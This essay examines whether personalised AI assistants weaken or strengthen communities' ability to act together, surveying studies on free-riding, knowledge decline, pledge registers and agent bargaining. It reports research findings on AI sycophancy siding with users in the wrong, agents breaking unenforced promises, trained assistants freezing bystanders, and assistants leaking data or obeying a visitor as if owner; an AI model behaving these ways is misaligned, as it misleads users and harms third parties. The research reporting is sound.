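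One piece of cautious advice could have a large effect. In a well-known example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, 100 people differ in how many others must act before they join in. One needs nobody, one needs one other person, one needs two, and so on up to 99. The person who needs nobody starts, a second person follows, and eventually all 100 take part. But if the second person needs two others to act first instead of one, the first person acts alone. An assistant could cause this by making the second person slightly more cautious, or reverse it by making her slightly bolder.

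Olson expected small groups to do better. On a street of four households, each unit given would return 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 to the giver, so even a selfish user's assistant should recommend giving. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom also criticised Olson's account of large groups. As Hila (2026) explains in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Ostrom found that people who deal with each other repeatedly and can talk often cooperate, because they favour those who return favours. An assistant that considered what the neighbours will think next year might therefore tell even a selfish user to give.

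Hila sees a similar problem in how people use AI. Each person saves effort by accepting AI's answers without checking them, but if everyone does so, shared standards of knowledge decline. Hila has no data on how often this happens, and thinks communication and institutional rules could prevent it.

### When helping one person costs another

Assistants that act for their users can also make it harder for other people to act. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call this bystander disempowerment. In their example, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to coordinate. The market model of personalisation leaves out such effects.

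Yang and colleagues measure a person's influence by how much her next few actions reveal about the resulting situation. If she has four equally likely moves and each leads to a different outcome, her influence is 2 bits, the information needed to pick one of four. If something blocks her way and all four moves leave her in the same place, her influence is 0. They measure how much an assistant disempowers her by taking her influence when an assistant acts at random and subtracting her influence when a trained assistant is helping someone else.

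Their theorem is about actions that increase the user's influence and reduce the bystander's. Suppose a trained assistant chooses such actions more often than one acting at random would. If the resulting harm to the bystander outweighs anything she gains from the assistant's other actions, she loses influence overall. This follows almost directly from the assumptions. It shows that an assistant can disempower people without anyone intending it, but not how often that happens.

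To find out, Yang and colleagues trained assistants in simulated worlds, which were 5×5 grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each moved around trying to reach their own goals. Some assistants tried to increase the user's influence, while others guessed her current goal and helped her reach it. The table shows how often the bystander lost influence, with 100 random layouts in each row:

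| What the assistant could do | It increased the user's influence | It guessed the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More powerful assistants weren't always worse for the bystander, and once assistants were powerful, their objective made a large difference to her. Those that guessed the user's goal often froze her, and Yang and colleagues suspect this was because they treated her movements as noise. Those that increased the user's influence already allowed for a bystander who moved at random, so they had less reason to freeze her.

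Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that gave equal weight to the user's influence and the bystander's. In 106 layouts where an assistant working only for the user had disempowered the bystander, this one increased the bystander's influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user did significantly worse at reaching her goals.

These percentages don't carry over to a town. Each grid had a single assistant and a bystander who never learned to work around it. If every resident had an assistant, each would be both a user and a bystander, and nobody knows whether the gains and losses would cancel out. The results also depend on comparing the trained assistant with a random one. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The bystander counted as disempowered because the trained assistant left the box there, but would also have stayed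 trapped with no assistant at all.

Real assistants affect people they don't work for. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these effects. For example, an assistant may reveal one person's stored data to another user, or mistake a visitor's words for an instruction from its owner. The review included only studies that described a risk, so it can't show how common these problems are.

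### Private answers and public knowledge

People also contribute unintentionally to what a community knows. A resident who investigates why her well water smells learns about her own well, and if she talks about it, her neighbours learn a little about the pollution.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this side effect in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a person can use knowledge about her own situation, such as what is in her well, only if she also has general knowledge, such as how a chemical affects health. Her effort produces both kinds of knowledge. But she adds too little to general knowledge to notice any benefit from it, so she ignores this contribution when deciding how much effort to make.

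AI then gives everyone accurate advice about their own situation, and they make less effort. At first this leaves them better off. But general knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, and people are now doing less to renew it. Let X be the precision of general knowledge, C what everyone's effort adds to it in one period, and D the uncertainty that changes in the world add. Then:

next X = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ (X + C) + D)

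If X and C are both 4 and D is 1/8, X stays at 4, so knowledge is stable. If AI halves C to 2, X falls to about 3.4 after one period and would settle at 3.1 if C stayed at 2. But in the model people then cut their effort further, because effort benefits them less when there is less general knowledge to combine it with.

Whether the decline stops depends on how much people cut their effort when the reward for it falls, which economists call the elasticity of effort. The critical value here is 4, at which people cut their effort by about a third when the reward falls by 10%. Below that value, knowledge settles at a lower level, but above it, knowledge disappears if it starts out too low or if the AI's advice is accurate enough.

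The number 4 comes from the case where knowledge is almost gone. Keeping it at a low level X takes effort proportional to X², while the payoff from effort is proportional to √X. With an elasticity of 4, people's effort is proportional to (√X)⁴, which is also X². With a higher elasticity, effort shrinks faster than X² as X falls, and people do too little to maintain what is left.

In this model, more accurate AI advice can eventually make people worse off even without a collapse, because the loss of general knowledge outweighs the benefit of better personal advice. Sharing knowledge among more people always helps in the model. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, says the analysis implies that there should be a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy.

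Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, make five objections:

- The model has two fixed kinds of knowledge and no room for new ones that AI might create.
- It assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although AI systems already do so in biology, mathematics and weather forecasting.
- Nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, which probably varies a lot. Doctors, for example, have licences and reputations to protect.
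- People have feared for human knowledge before, starting with Socrates's worry that writing would make people forgetful.
- A cap on accuracy is unrealistic, because no company wants to make its own product worse.

Of these, the missing measurement weakens the prediction of collapse most, since an elasticity above 4 would be a very strong reaction. Robbins adds in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations, so older people can't pass on what they know. Acemoglu and colleagues do extend their model to include AI that generates new knowledge. Some general knowledge then survives, but the other results hold as long as AI isn't a perfect substitute for human effort.

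AI's scientific discoveries also don't replace everything that people learn from each other. A system that predicts protein structures won't help the ten families whose children have a rash find out that other children have it too.

### What happened to public questions after ChatGPT

The best evidence that private answers replace public ones comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares it with four similar sites: a Russian and a Chinese programming site, whose users had trouble accessing ChatGPT, and two mathematics sites, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. Six months after ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites. Beginners and experts both posted less,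 and the remaining posts got much the same ratings as before, so ChatGPT wasn't only replacing poor questions.

Programmers asked about 1.3 million questions on Stack Overflow in 2022, but only 109,000 in the whole of 2025 and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). AI isn't the only cause of the decline, since the yearly total had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and many newcomers had found the site unwelcoming.

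A related site for developers using the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum was also weakening before ChatGPT. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that the most highly rated members' share of accepted answers fell from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022. It also reports that questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and that the typical wait for a first answer rose from about 3 hours to 13.

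Programmers appear to ask each other far fewer advanced questions on Stack Overflow than they did in 2022, although early results suggested that people would keep asking each other about new problems. Research described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders* found that posts on familiar topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, found that advanced questions grew from 15% to 53.8% of questions about the programming language Python, and concluded that complex knowledge persists. But the total number of questions fell so much that, if those percentages applied to the whole site, programmers would have asked about 17,000 advanced questions a month in 2022 and 1,800 in December 2025.

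Reddit is a better guide to life outside programming because people discuss almost everything there. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 communities that give advice on subjects such as law, money and health with 90 hobby communities. Their main estimate is that posts to the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and they rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts had not increased enough to hide even the smallest decline that earlier research reported on Reddit.

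They also ran the same comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found apparent effects as large as those in earlier studies. Different types of community had already been diverging for years, which can easily look like an effect of AI. But their main comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots, so it can't rule out a later decline.

Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may have moved their discussions to private chats and company websites instead of stopping them. The difference matters for the total stock of knowledge, but less for a town's ability to act, which depends on residents seeing that their neighbours are worried too.

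### A filter instead of a hearing

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when something gets worse, people can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). One of the book's examples is the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have complained most had switched to lorries, and the government covered the railway's losses, so its managers had little reason to improve it.

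Buying a water filter is a kind of exit. Suppose a factory's pollution will do 30 units of harm to each of 100 households. A filter costs 15 and prevents 20 units of harm, so a household that buys one still loses 25. Treating the factory's waste would prevent all the harm and cost the town 1,800, or 18 per household. Treatment is better for every household, but it takes a campaign, while an assistant can order a filter right away. Once every household has a filter, treatment would save each of them only the remaining 10 units of harm, and it would still cost 18. The campaign then loses its supporters, and every household ends up 7 units worse off than if the town had treated the waste instead.

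A kitchen filter eventually wears out, and it doesn't help the fish, which the example leaves out. Exit can also be the right choice. If the council will take three years to act, the mother shouldn't let her children drink the water in the meantime. Hirschman also noted that people who can credibly threaten to leave may be taken more seriously when they complain. But steerable assistants are designed to find what suits one person, and this will often be something that person can do alone. They could just as easily help the person complain, and nobody has measured whether they more often help people complain or act alone.

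### Preferences that form in groups

Olson's residents know what they want before they meet anyone. Another view of democracy, drawing on the philosopher John Dewey and the social reformer Jane Addams, is that people mostly work out what they want politically in lasting groups, such as families, churches, unions and parties. For Dewey, a public forms when people affected by the same problem recognise it and act together. They can keep their own interests but learn to bargain over them, and can accept losing today because they expect to deal with the same people again.

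David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes a public that formed around an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but then had to make room for patients and donors' families, who had different ideas of what was fair. Reaching a compromise that most could accept took ten years. In Minnesota, a coalition called ISAIAH brings together churches, Islamic centres, childcare centres and rural groups, whose interests often differ. It helped to pass a large package of social legislation in 2023, when its allies had a one-seat majority in the state senate.

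If this view is right, an assistant that faithfully serves its user's current preferences could leave her with preferences she would otherwise have outgrown. In a residents' group, the mother who can't stand politics might have discovered that the teacher's complaint was also about her children's health, and the teacher might have learned why the factory worker is afraid of losing his job. An assistant can describe these views to its user, but she won't have the relationship with it that she has with neighbours she owes favours to and meets at the school gate.

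People can use an assistant and still go to church, and nobody has shown that assistants draw people away from lasting groups. Such groups can also shut out newcomers or keep old feuds alive.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Groups last only if their members make up after they fall out, and sycophancy can make that harder. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models still took the poster's side 51% of the time.

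They then ran three experiments with Americans. Participants got either a sycophantic reply about a conflict or one that was willing to tell them they were wrong, and rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how the sycophantic group's ratings differed from the other group's:

| Type of conflict | Participants | Willingness to make amends | Belief that they were right |
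|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | 28% lower | 62% higher |
| Imagined, with a reply described as human or AI | 801 | 21% lower | 43% higher |
| Real, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 10% lower | 25% higher |

Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author significantly changed these effects. Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use that AI again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may partly explain the effects.

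The effect was smallest for real conflicts, which are the best guide to ordinary life. Cheng and colleagues also compared two kinds of AI reply, without a group that received no reply. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the more critical AI made people more willing to apologise, which would be good news about assistants designed that way. The experiments measured what people said they would do about a private quarrel after a single exchange. They make it plausible that the teacher and the factory worker would find it harder to work together again after a bitter meeting if each had gone home to an assistant that took their side, but they don't show that either would stop coming to meetings.

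### Making it cheaper to take part

Assistants also reduce the effort of taking part. A resident who works nights could ask one to explain a long permit application, find the hearing date and draft an objection in a language she doesn't write well. An assistant could help the families with the rash turn their notes into a report a doctor could use. Kallel and El Louadi make a similar point about knowledge, that AI can help a programmer turn a private fix into public instructions. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* also suggests that chatbots could help members answer more of each other's questions, though they could instead replace the community.

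Suppose the residents in Olson's example contribute work instead of money, and an assistant reduces the effort each unit of work takes. A selfish resident still gets back only 0.05 per unit, so she will contribute only if the effort falls by more than 95%. A resident who values her neighbours' gains at a tenth of her own gets 0.05 for herself plus 0.1 × 4.95 for theirs, or about 0.55 in all, so she will contribute once the effort falls by 46%. Assistants could therefore lead many people who care a little about their neighbours to contribute, even if selfish people still don't.

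But people also face risks that don't depend on effort. An assistant can write the factory worker's speech, but it can't protect him if his employer retaliates. Participation may also carry less weight when it takes little effort. If an objection takes ten seconds to produce, the council can't tell from 400 objections how many people care enough to turn up. Residents may then need to do something that still takes effort, such as sitting through a three-hour hearing, to show that they are serious.

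None of this research followed people after they got an assistant to see whether they went to more meetings, gave more money or joined more groups. Social media in Russia and mobile phones in Africa seem to have increased protest at least partly by putting people in touch with each other, which an assistant doesn't do when it drafts a separate objection for each resident.

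## Could personal assistants make it easier to act together?

In principle they could, and this is the best reason to doubt the worry about steerable assistants. An assistant that served its user well would notice when she would gain more from joint action than from acting alone, and would help arrange it. In the water filter example, a household that bought a filter still ended up 25 units worse off, while treating the factory's waste would have cost it 18. An assistant that only recommends a filter has therefore advised the mother badly, even by her own standards. A better one would ask her whether she would pay 18 if the other 99 households did too, then ask their assistants the same question.

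Experiments suggest that AI agents can find partners and strike deals for people. But much of what the mother's assistant would need, such as a way to enforce deals and a shared place to make offers, doesn't come from tuning it to her.

### Starting with everyone instead of the first volunteer

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Mark Granovetter defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before she joins in. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, with one person at each, everyone acts. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only the person with a threshold of 0 acts, even though the average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51.

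Suppose 100 residents with that second set of thresholds are deciding whether to speak against the factory. All of them would still speak if the others did. The most hesitant person needs 99 others, and there are 99. The town only lacks a way to get from one speaker to 100, and conditional pledges could provide it. Each resident's assistant sends a pledge to a common register, for example that she will speak if at least two others do. The register is a program that works as follows:

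1. Assume that everyone who pledged will act.
2. Remove anyone whose condition the remaining group doesn't meet.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nobody left to remove, then tell the remaining people that their pledges are binding.

In this town, the register removes nobody, so all 100 speak. The register produces the largest group whose members are all satisfied, while waiting for volunteers produces the smallest.

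The largest group may not include everyone. Suppose ten residents are considering the hearing. Eight have thresholds of 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8, and two won't speak at all. The register starts with eight pledges, so each person has seven others, and it removes the person who needs eight. Each person left has six others, so it removes the one who needs seven. That leaves five others each, so it removes the one who needs six. The remaining five have four others each, which is enough for all of them. Without the register, nobody would have spoken, because nobody was willing to go first.

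With pledges, people also need to know less about each other. In the regime-change game, residents stayed at home because they couldn't predict whether others would speak, and speaking would leave them worse off if too few did. Someone can safely make a pledge that binds only if enough others join, even if they expect to be the only one. Residents therefore don't need common knowledge of how angry everyone is, as long as they know that the register exists and trust it.

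Conditional pledges don't require AI. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter, for example, has long charged backers only if a project reaches its target. Assistants could extend the idea to hundreds of matters too small for anyone to run a campaign about.

### What the register needs

| Requirement | What a tuned assistant can supply | What needs a shared institution |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful pledges | A good estimate of how many others its user needs | Rules that make exaggeration pointless, and proof that each pledge comes from a real resident |
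| Enforcement | Reminders, and payments she has authorised | Deposits, contracts and courts |
| Privacy | Control over what leaves her conversations | A register that reveals no names unless a group forms |
| A trusted register | A warning if the terms look bad | An operator that users of all assistants accept |
| Common knowledge that the register exists | A mention to its own user | A public announcement of one place to pledge |

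Tuning helps most with the first requirement, because an assistant that knows its user can state her threshold better than a form could. It can also recognise that a joint action serves her for her own reasons, even if her neighbours' reasons differ.

If she wants to speak when 30 others do, she has no reason to lie about that number. If she gave a lower number, she might have to speak with too few others, and if she gave a higher one, she might miss a group she wanted to join. She does have a reason to lie if she would rather leave the speaking to others.

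Promises to speak are harder to enforce than promises to give money. An assistant can transfer 18 units, but it can't make the factory worker stand up at the hearing. A deposit that he gets back if he turns up might help.

Privacy matters because the town's main employer would want a list of the residents willing to accuse it. But privacy can also prevent agents from agreeing. *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (Ko and Jin, 2026) describes a hypothetical home whose devices try to work out whether a teenager is depressed. His phone classifies him as fine and his bed classifies him as depressed, but privacy rules stop them from sharing their evidence. The devices split two against two, with one abstaining, and do nothing. A pledge register avoids some of this trouble because it needs only a number from each person, not her reasons.

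Residents also need to use the same register. Suppose 100 people will each act only if at least 60 others do, and half of them pledge on one company's register and half on another's. Neither register would have enough pledges for anyone to act, although all 100 would have acted if they had used the same one. The split between VK and Facebook may have hindered Russian protesters in a similar way.

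### Agents that bargain

Assistants could also negotiate. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if people's rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, they will reach an efficient deal whoever holds the rights. In the filter example, pollution does 3,000 units of harm to the town and treatment costs 1,800. If residents have a right to clean water, the factory will treat its waste, because that is cheaper than compensating them. If the factory has a right to pollute, residents can pay it between 1,800 and 3,000 to stop. The river is clean either way, but in the second case each household pays at least 18.

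People who want to make a deal have to find each other, agree on terms and check that everyone sticks to them. Economists call the costs of doing this transaction costs, and they often prevent deals. Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in the 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that personal AI agents could nearly eliminate these costs. Krier imagines a delivery truck whose agent sees a higher price for driving down a street where a child has asthma. In another of the essay's examples, a factory's owner wants to pollute more, and the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition "in a nanosecond" and state the price they would accept.

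Krier doesn't think bargaining can replace government. Courts would still enforce contracts, and voters would decide who starts with which rights. The state might pay for poor people to have basic agents, and it would forbid some dangers, such as man-made pandemics, no matter how much anyone offered to pay.

In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more cautious. They expect agents to make some theoretically attractive systems practical, such as matching workers to jobs using full rankings of thousands of options. They also suggest that agents could ask awkward questions safely. A job applicant may be afraid to ask about maternity leave, but if every applicant's agent asks every permitted question, asking reveals nothing about her. Residents could use the same method to find out who would speak against the factory.

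But Shahidi and colleagues call the overall effect on welfare an open empirical question. Messages that take little effort to write can flood the people who have to read them, as AI-written job applications already do. They also distinguish agents that users bring with them from agents that a platform lends them. A borrowed agent may work well on its own platform but steer its user towards the platform's interests.

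Hope for such systems is growing. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, imagines agents that easily "mobilise, negotiate, and verify" for people. Forethought expects near-term AI to make it much easier for groups to coordinate.

### Free bargaining isn't enough

If a deal needs everyone's consent, one person can hold out for more money. Krier suggests that homeowners' agents privately submit the lowest payment each homeowner would accept, and that software combine these figures into one offer with a common price. A homeowner can sometimes still gain by exaggerating, although Krier argues that nobody would. Suppose a developer would pay three households up to 100 each, and the least they would accept is 20, 30 and 50. If all must agree and all get the same price, that price is 50. The third household could claim 90 and get 90, although it risks losing the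 deal if it overestimates the developer's limit. To discourage inflated claims, Krier proposes charging people a percentage of whatever price they name.

A different problem arises when residents have to pay. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, point out that if bargaining is truly voluntary, people can refuse to join it. Mancur Olson, the second author, also described the free-rider problem.

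Their argument applies to the clean-up fund, in which 100 residents have 10 units each and every unit paid in returns 0.05 to each of them. Suppose residents first choose whether to join the talks, and those who join then do whatever is best for them as a group. If a group of 20 gives everything, each member gets back exactly 10 and gains nothing, while in a group of 21 each gets back 10.5. In a group of 50, each member gets 25, but anyone who leaves would end up with 34.5, because the other 49 would still give. People therefore have a reason to leave until only 21 remain. The fund then gets 210 units instead of 1,000, even though talking is free. If joining the talks costs each person more than half a unit, even the deal among 21 fails.

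In Dixit and Olson's model, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs rule out the efficient one. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, find a related problem with facilities from which people can be excluded, such as a private pool. Some people do better by staying out while others build the facility and negotiating access later. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that automate too much. In its model, each firm gains from automating further whatever the others do, so even free negotiation between them fails.

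People seem to do somewhat better than this theory predicts. Hong and Lim (2016) tested Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory and found that participants fell short of full efficiency, but by less than predicted, particularly in larger groups.

A pledge register can help with free-riding if pledges bind only when a fixed number of people sign. Suppose pledges to the clean-up fund bind only if all 100 residents sign. Anyone who refuses then ends up with 10 instead of 50, so even selfish residents should sign. But one stubborn or absent resident can block the plan. If the register needs only 90 signatures, ten people can refuse and end up with 55 each while the other 90 get 45, and residents may quarrel over who the ten should be. If only 89 sign, they will be tempted to go ahead anyway, and people who expect that have less reason to sign. The rule works only if the signatories can't change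 it, and being loyal to one user doesn't give an assistant the power to guarantee that.

### Could assistants read each other's code?

Assistants can also make commitments by showing each other how they will decide. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called the result a program equilibrium.

Suppose the mother and the teacher are each deciding whether to help pay for a water test. If both pay, each gets 3, and if neither pays, each gets 1. If only one pays, she gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays.

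Now suppose each woman submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. Both submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, pay. Otherwise, don't." The programs match, so both pay and each woman gains 3. If the mother submits anything else, the teacher's program won't pay, and the mother gets at most 1. The same is true in reverse, so neither woman can gain by changing only her own program.

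Requiring identical text is fragile, since an extra comma in one program would end the cooperation. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program, which usually simulates the other program and copies its choice. With a small probability, it cooperates without running the simulation, so two such programs don't simulate each other forever.

Steerable assistants are poorly suited to this. They differ from user to user by design, their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like a short program, and companies often keep those numbers secret. It would be more realistic for every assistant to hand the decision to one short, public pledge program, so that the part that made cooperation possible would be the same for everyone.

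Tennenholtz also showed that readable programs can support many different outcomes, as long as each player gets at least what she could guarantee herself alone. Cooperation is only one of these outcomes, so readable programs don't ensure it.

### How AI agents deal with each other

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep their promises. Pairs of identical models played a board game in which they often needed coloured chips from each other to reach a goal. They could promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced these promises. Across six models, agents failed to keep 32% of them on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models.

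Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate contracts, which software turned into code and enforced. The average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where only one player could reach the goal alone, the other player gained most.

Contracts left in ordinary language worked less well than coded ones. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal in 46% of games with an ordinary-language contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a coded one. Agents with ordinary-language contracts seemed to assume that the contract covered everything they needed, and stopped trading. Pledges such as "I'll support the campaign" could cause similar problems, because two assistants may interpret them differently.

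The game had only two players, and *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) notes that experiments this small can't show how larger coalitions form. Imas and Krishnan tested larger groups in a barter game where each agent started with one good and wanted another. In groups of 8 to 12 agents who could only swap with each other, fewer than half of the transactions succeeded. A central planner helped slightly. Agents could also issue IOUs, but these never came to be used as money, even though the models could state in conversation that money would help. When Imas and Krishnan added a common exchange with money, the success rate reached 100%. Unlike a real exchange, this one had fixed prices and worked perfectly, but the result suggests that agents need shared institutions and don't necessarily invent them.

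Finding the right partner is difficult too. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool gave them the three best matches. With an ordinary search, raising the number of results from 3 to 100 cut customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over good ones. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), some customers' agents kept approaching sellers even when staying out of the market would have been better. Current models are much more capable than these, so such mistakes may already be rarer.

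Agents have also struck real deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude buy and sell their belongings for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and most participants said they would do it again.

In parallel markets, Anthropic randomly gave some people a stronger model, Opus 4.5, to negotiate for them and others a weaker one, Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same items for $3.64 more on average, when the typical price was $12. It got $65 for a broken folding bike that Haiku sold for $38. The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice, since they rated their deals as equally fair. Telling an agent to haggle hard made no significant difference. In this small experiment, people could steer their agents' style, but their results depended on the model. So if a factory had a better negotiator than the residents, the residents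 might get a worse deal without realising it.

### A village with 239 agents

The most relevant field test took place in June 2026 at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long pop-up village in California. According to Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, participants received 239 personal agents, which could search the calendar and communicate with each other. The agents found 9,688 possible connections between people and showed participants 572 of them. In 147 cases, the people started chatting. For accepted connections, the agents typically negotiated in 4.9 seconds, while getting both people to say yes took 20 hours.

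One participant's agent spread the idea of a trip to the coast through private chats with other people's agents. Someone who heard about it this way created a group and posted the plan in the village's main Telegram channel. The agents found interested people through private messages, but a public post still helped bring those people together.

The agents also used up their shared AI credits, because each was serving its own user. Some participants had more promising introductions than they had time for. Cosmos Institute concludes that agents aligned with individuals don't automatically serve the group.

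The village was full of people who like building new technology. The organisers evaluated their own project without a comparison group, and didn't measure whether people did more together than they would have without agents. They suggest that agents could in future support conditional commitments, such as hosting a dinner if six others are interested, but they didn't test a register of such commitments.

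### Writing a statement the group can accept

Bargaining assumes that people already know what they want. An AI system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps groups discuss that instead. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Science* in 2024. A small group answers a question about public policy, and the machine looks for a statement that its members can all endorse:

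1. Each person writes an opinion in private.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the winner.
4. People criticise the winning statement, and the machine uses their criticisms to write a new one.

The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of British people.

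A preference of 56% is only a modest win, and agreeing with a statement is much easier than turning up at a hearing. But the design is important for steerable assistants because it uses personalisation to help produce a public signal. The second model predicts one person's preferences, much like the personal reward models used to tune assistants, but its predictions go into a single text that the whole group reads.

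In a related project, Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used AI to draft joint statements. Large majorities on both sides supported the statements, although people who choose peacebuilding are presumably more open to compromise than most. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes another method, Generative Social Choice, which produces a short list of statements so that no large group with similar views is left out. In a test on abortion policy, 84% of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

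AI can also change how people talk directly to each other. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which a language model suggested politer wording to Americans arguing about gun control. The participants accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, which improved the conversations and increased people's respect for their opponents' right to disagree.

Lazar and Manuali doubt that such systems belong in formal democratic decisions. They argue that a community needs fair and transparent procedures because people have unequal power and disagree deeply about morality. They also think some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves, not just for the decisions they produce, and that automating them would destroy that value. They are more hopeful about the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

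By that standard, a register may gather speakers for a council hearing but not cast residents' votes. The village came close to the second use when 82 AI personas created by its residents divided $10,000 among 35 proposals. The residents gave the personas values and instructions but didn't approve the final allocation. One resident said their persona voted much as they would have, while another had to correct a vote. Cosmos Institute worries that people represented this way would read fewer proposals and hear fewer opposing arguments. They would also miss the chance to change their minds together, which is part of the case for lasting groups.

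### Who else could use the register?

A register that finds the largest willing group works just as well for people planning to drive a family out of town. It would also help firms fix prices, since none would have to be the first to suggest it. Banning such pledges requires someone to read them and decide which are harmful, and that conflicts with keeping them private.

The factory could also sabotage the register with fake pledges. Suppose it adds 40 invented residents to 60 real ones, so the register shows 100 speakers. Anyone who needed at least 60 others to speak would find too few at the hearing, and might never trust the register again. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect such markets to need proof that each account belongs to a real person.

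Even an honest register gives its operator a lot of power. The operator knows what each resident is willing to do and how close the town is to acting. It could sell that knowledge to the factory, delay an announcement until after the hearing, or make some proposals easier to find than others. Residents would struggle to detect this, because a group the operator had blocked would look like one that never had enough support. Competition usually limits a company's power over its customers, but competing registers would divide the pledges unless they shared them.

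## Can shared ground be kept without taking control from users?

Some shared ground can be kept without taking control from users. Developers can give everyone the same facts and explain how they tuned an answer, and users lose almost no control. But those measures do little to help a town agree on what its problem is. Giving everyone the same first answer, or mentioning a residents' group, would probably do more, but both show people things they didn't ask for, and somebody has to choose what to show. The evidence for all these measures is indirect, since it comes from audits, ratings and social media rather than from towns that tried them.

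| Measure | Which claim in the worry it weakens | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Tune style but not facts | Answers differ in their facts | Slanted facts, unless she asks for them |
| Give a common answer first and tailor it on request | Answers differ from the start | Some time, and an answer that fits straight away |
| Show how an answer differs from others | People have fewer reference points in common | Some attention, and possibly some privacy |
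| Point to common sources and existing groups | People have fewer reference points and act together less | Freedom from unrequested suggestions |
| Run regular outside audits | None directly, but audits test the first two claims | Nothing, if auditors use invented accounts |

### Three tiers of limits

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, propose that users tune their assistants within limits that others set:

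- Tier One: a state, or a body such as the EU, sets restrictions that no company or user can change.
- Tier Two: the provider can add restrictions or requirements of its own.
- Tier Three: the user tailors whatever the first two tiers leave open.

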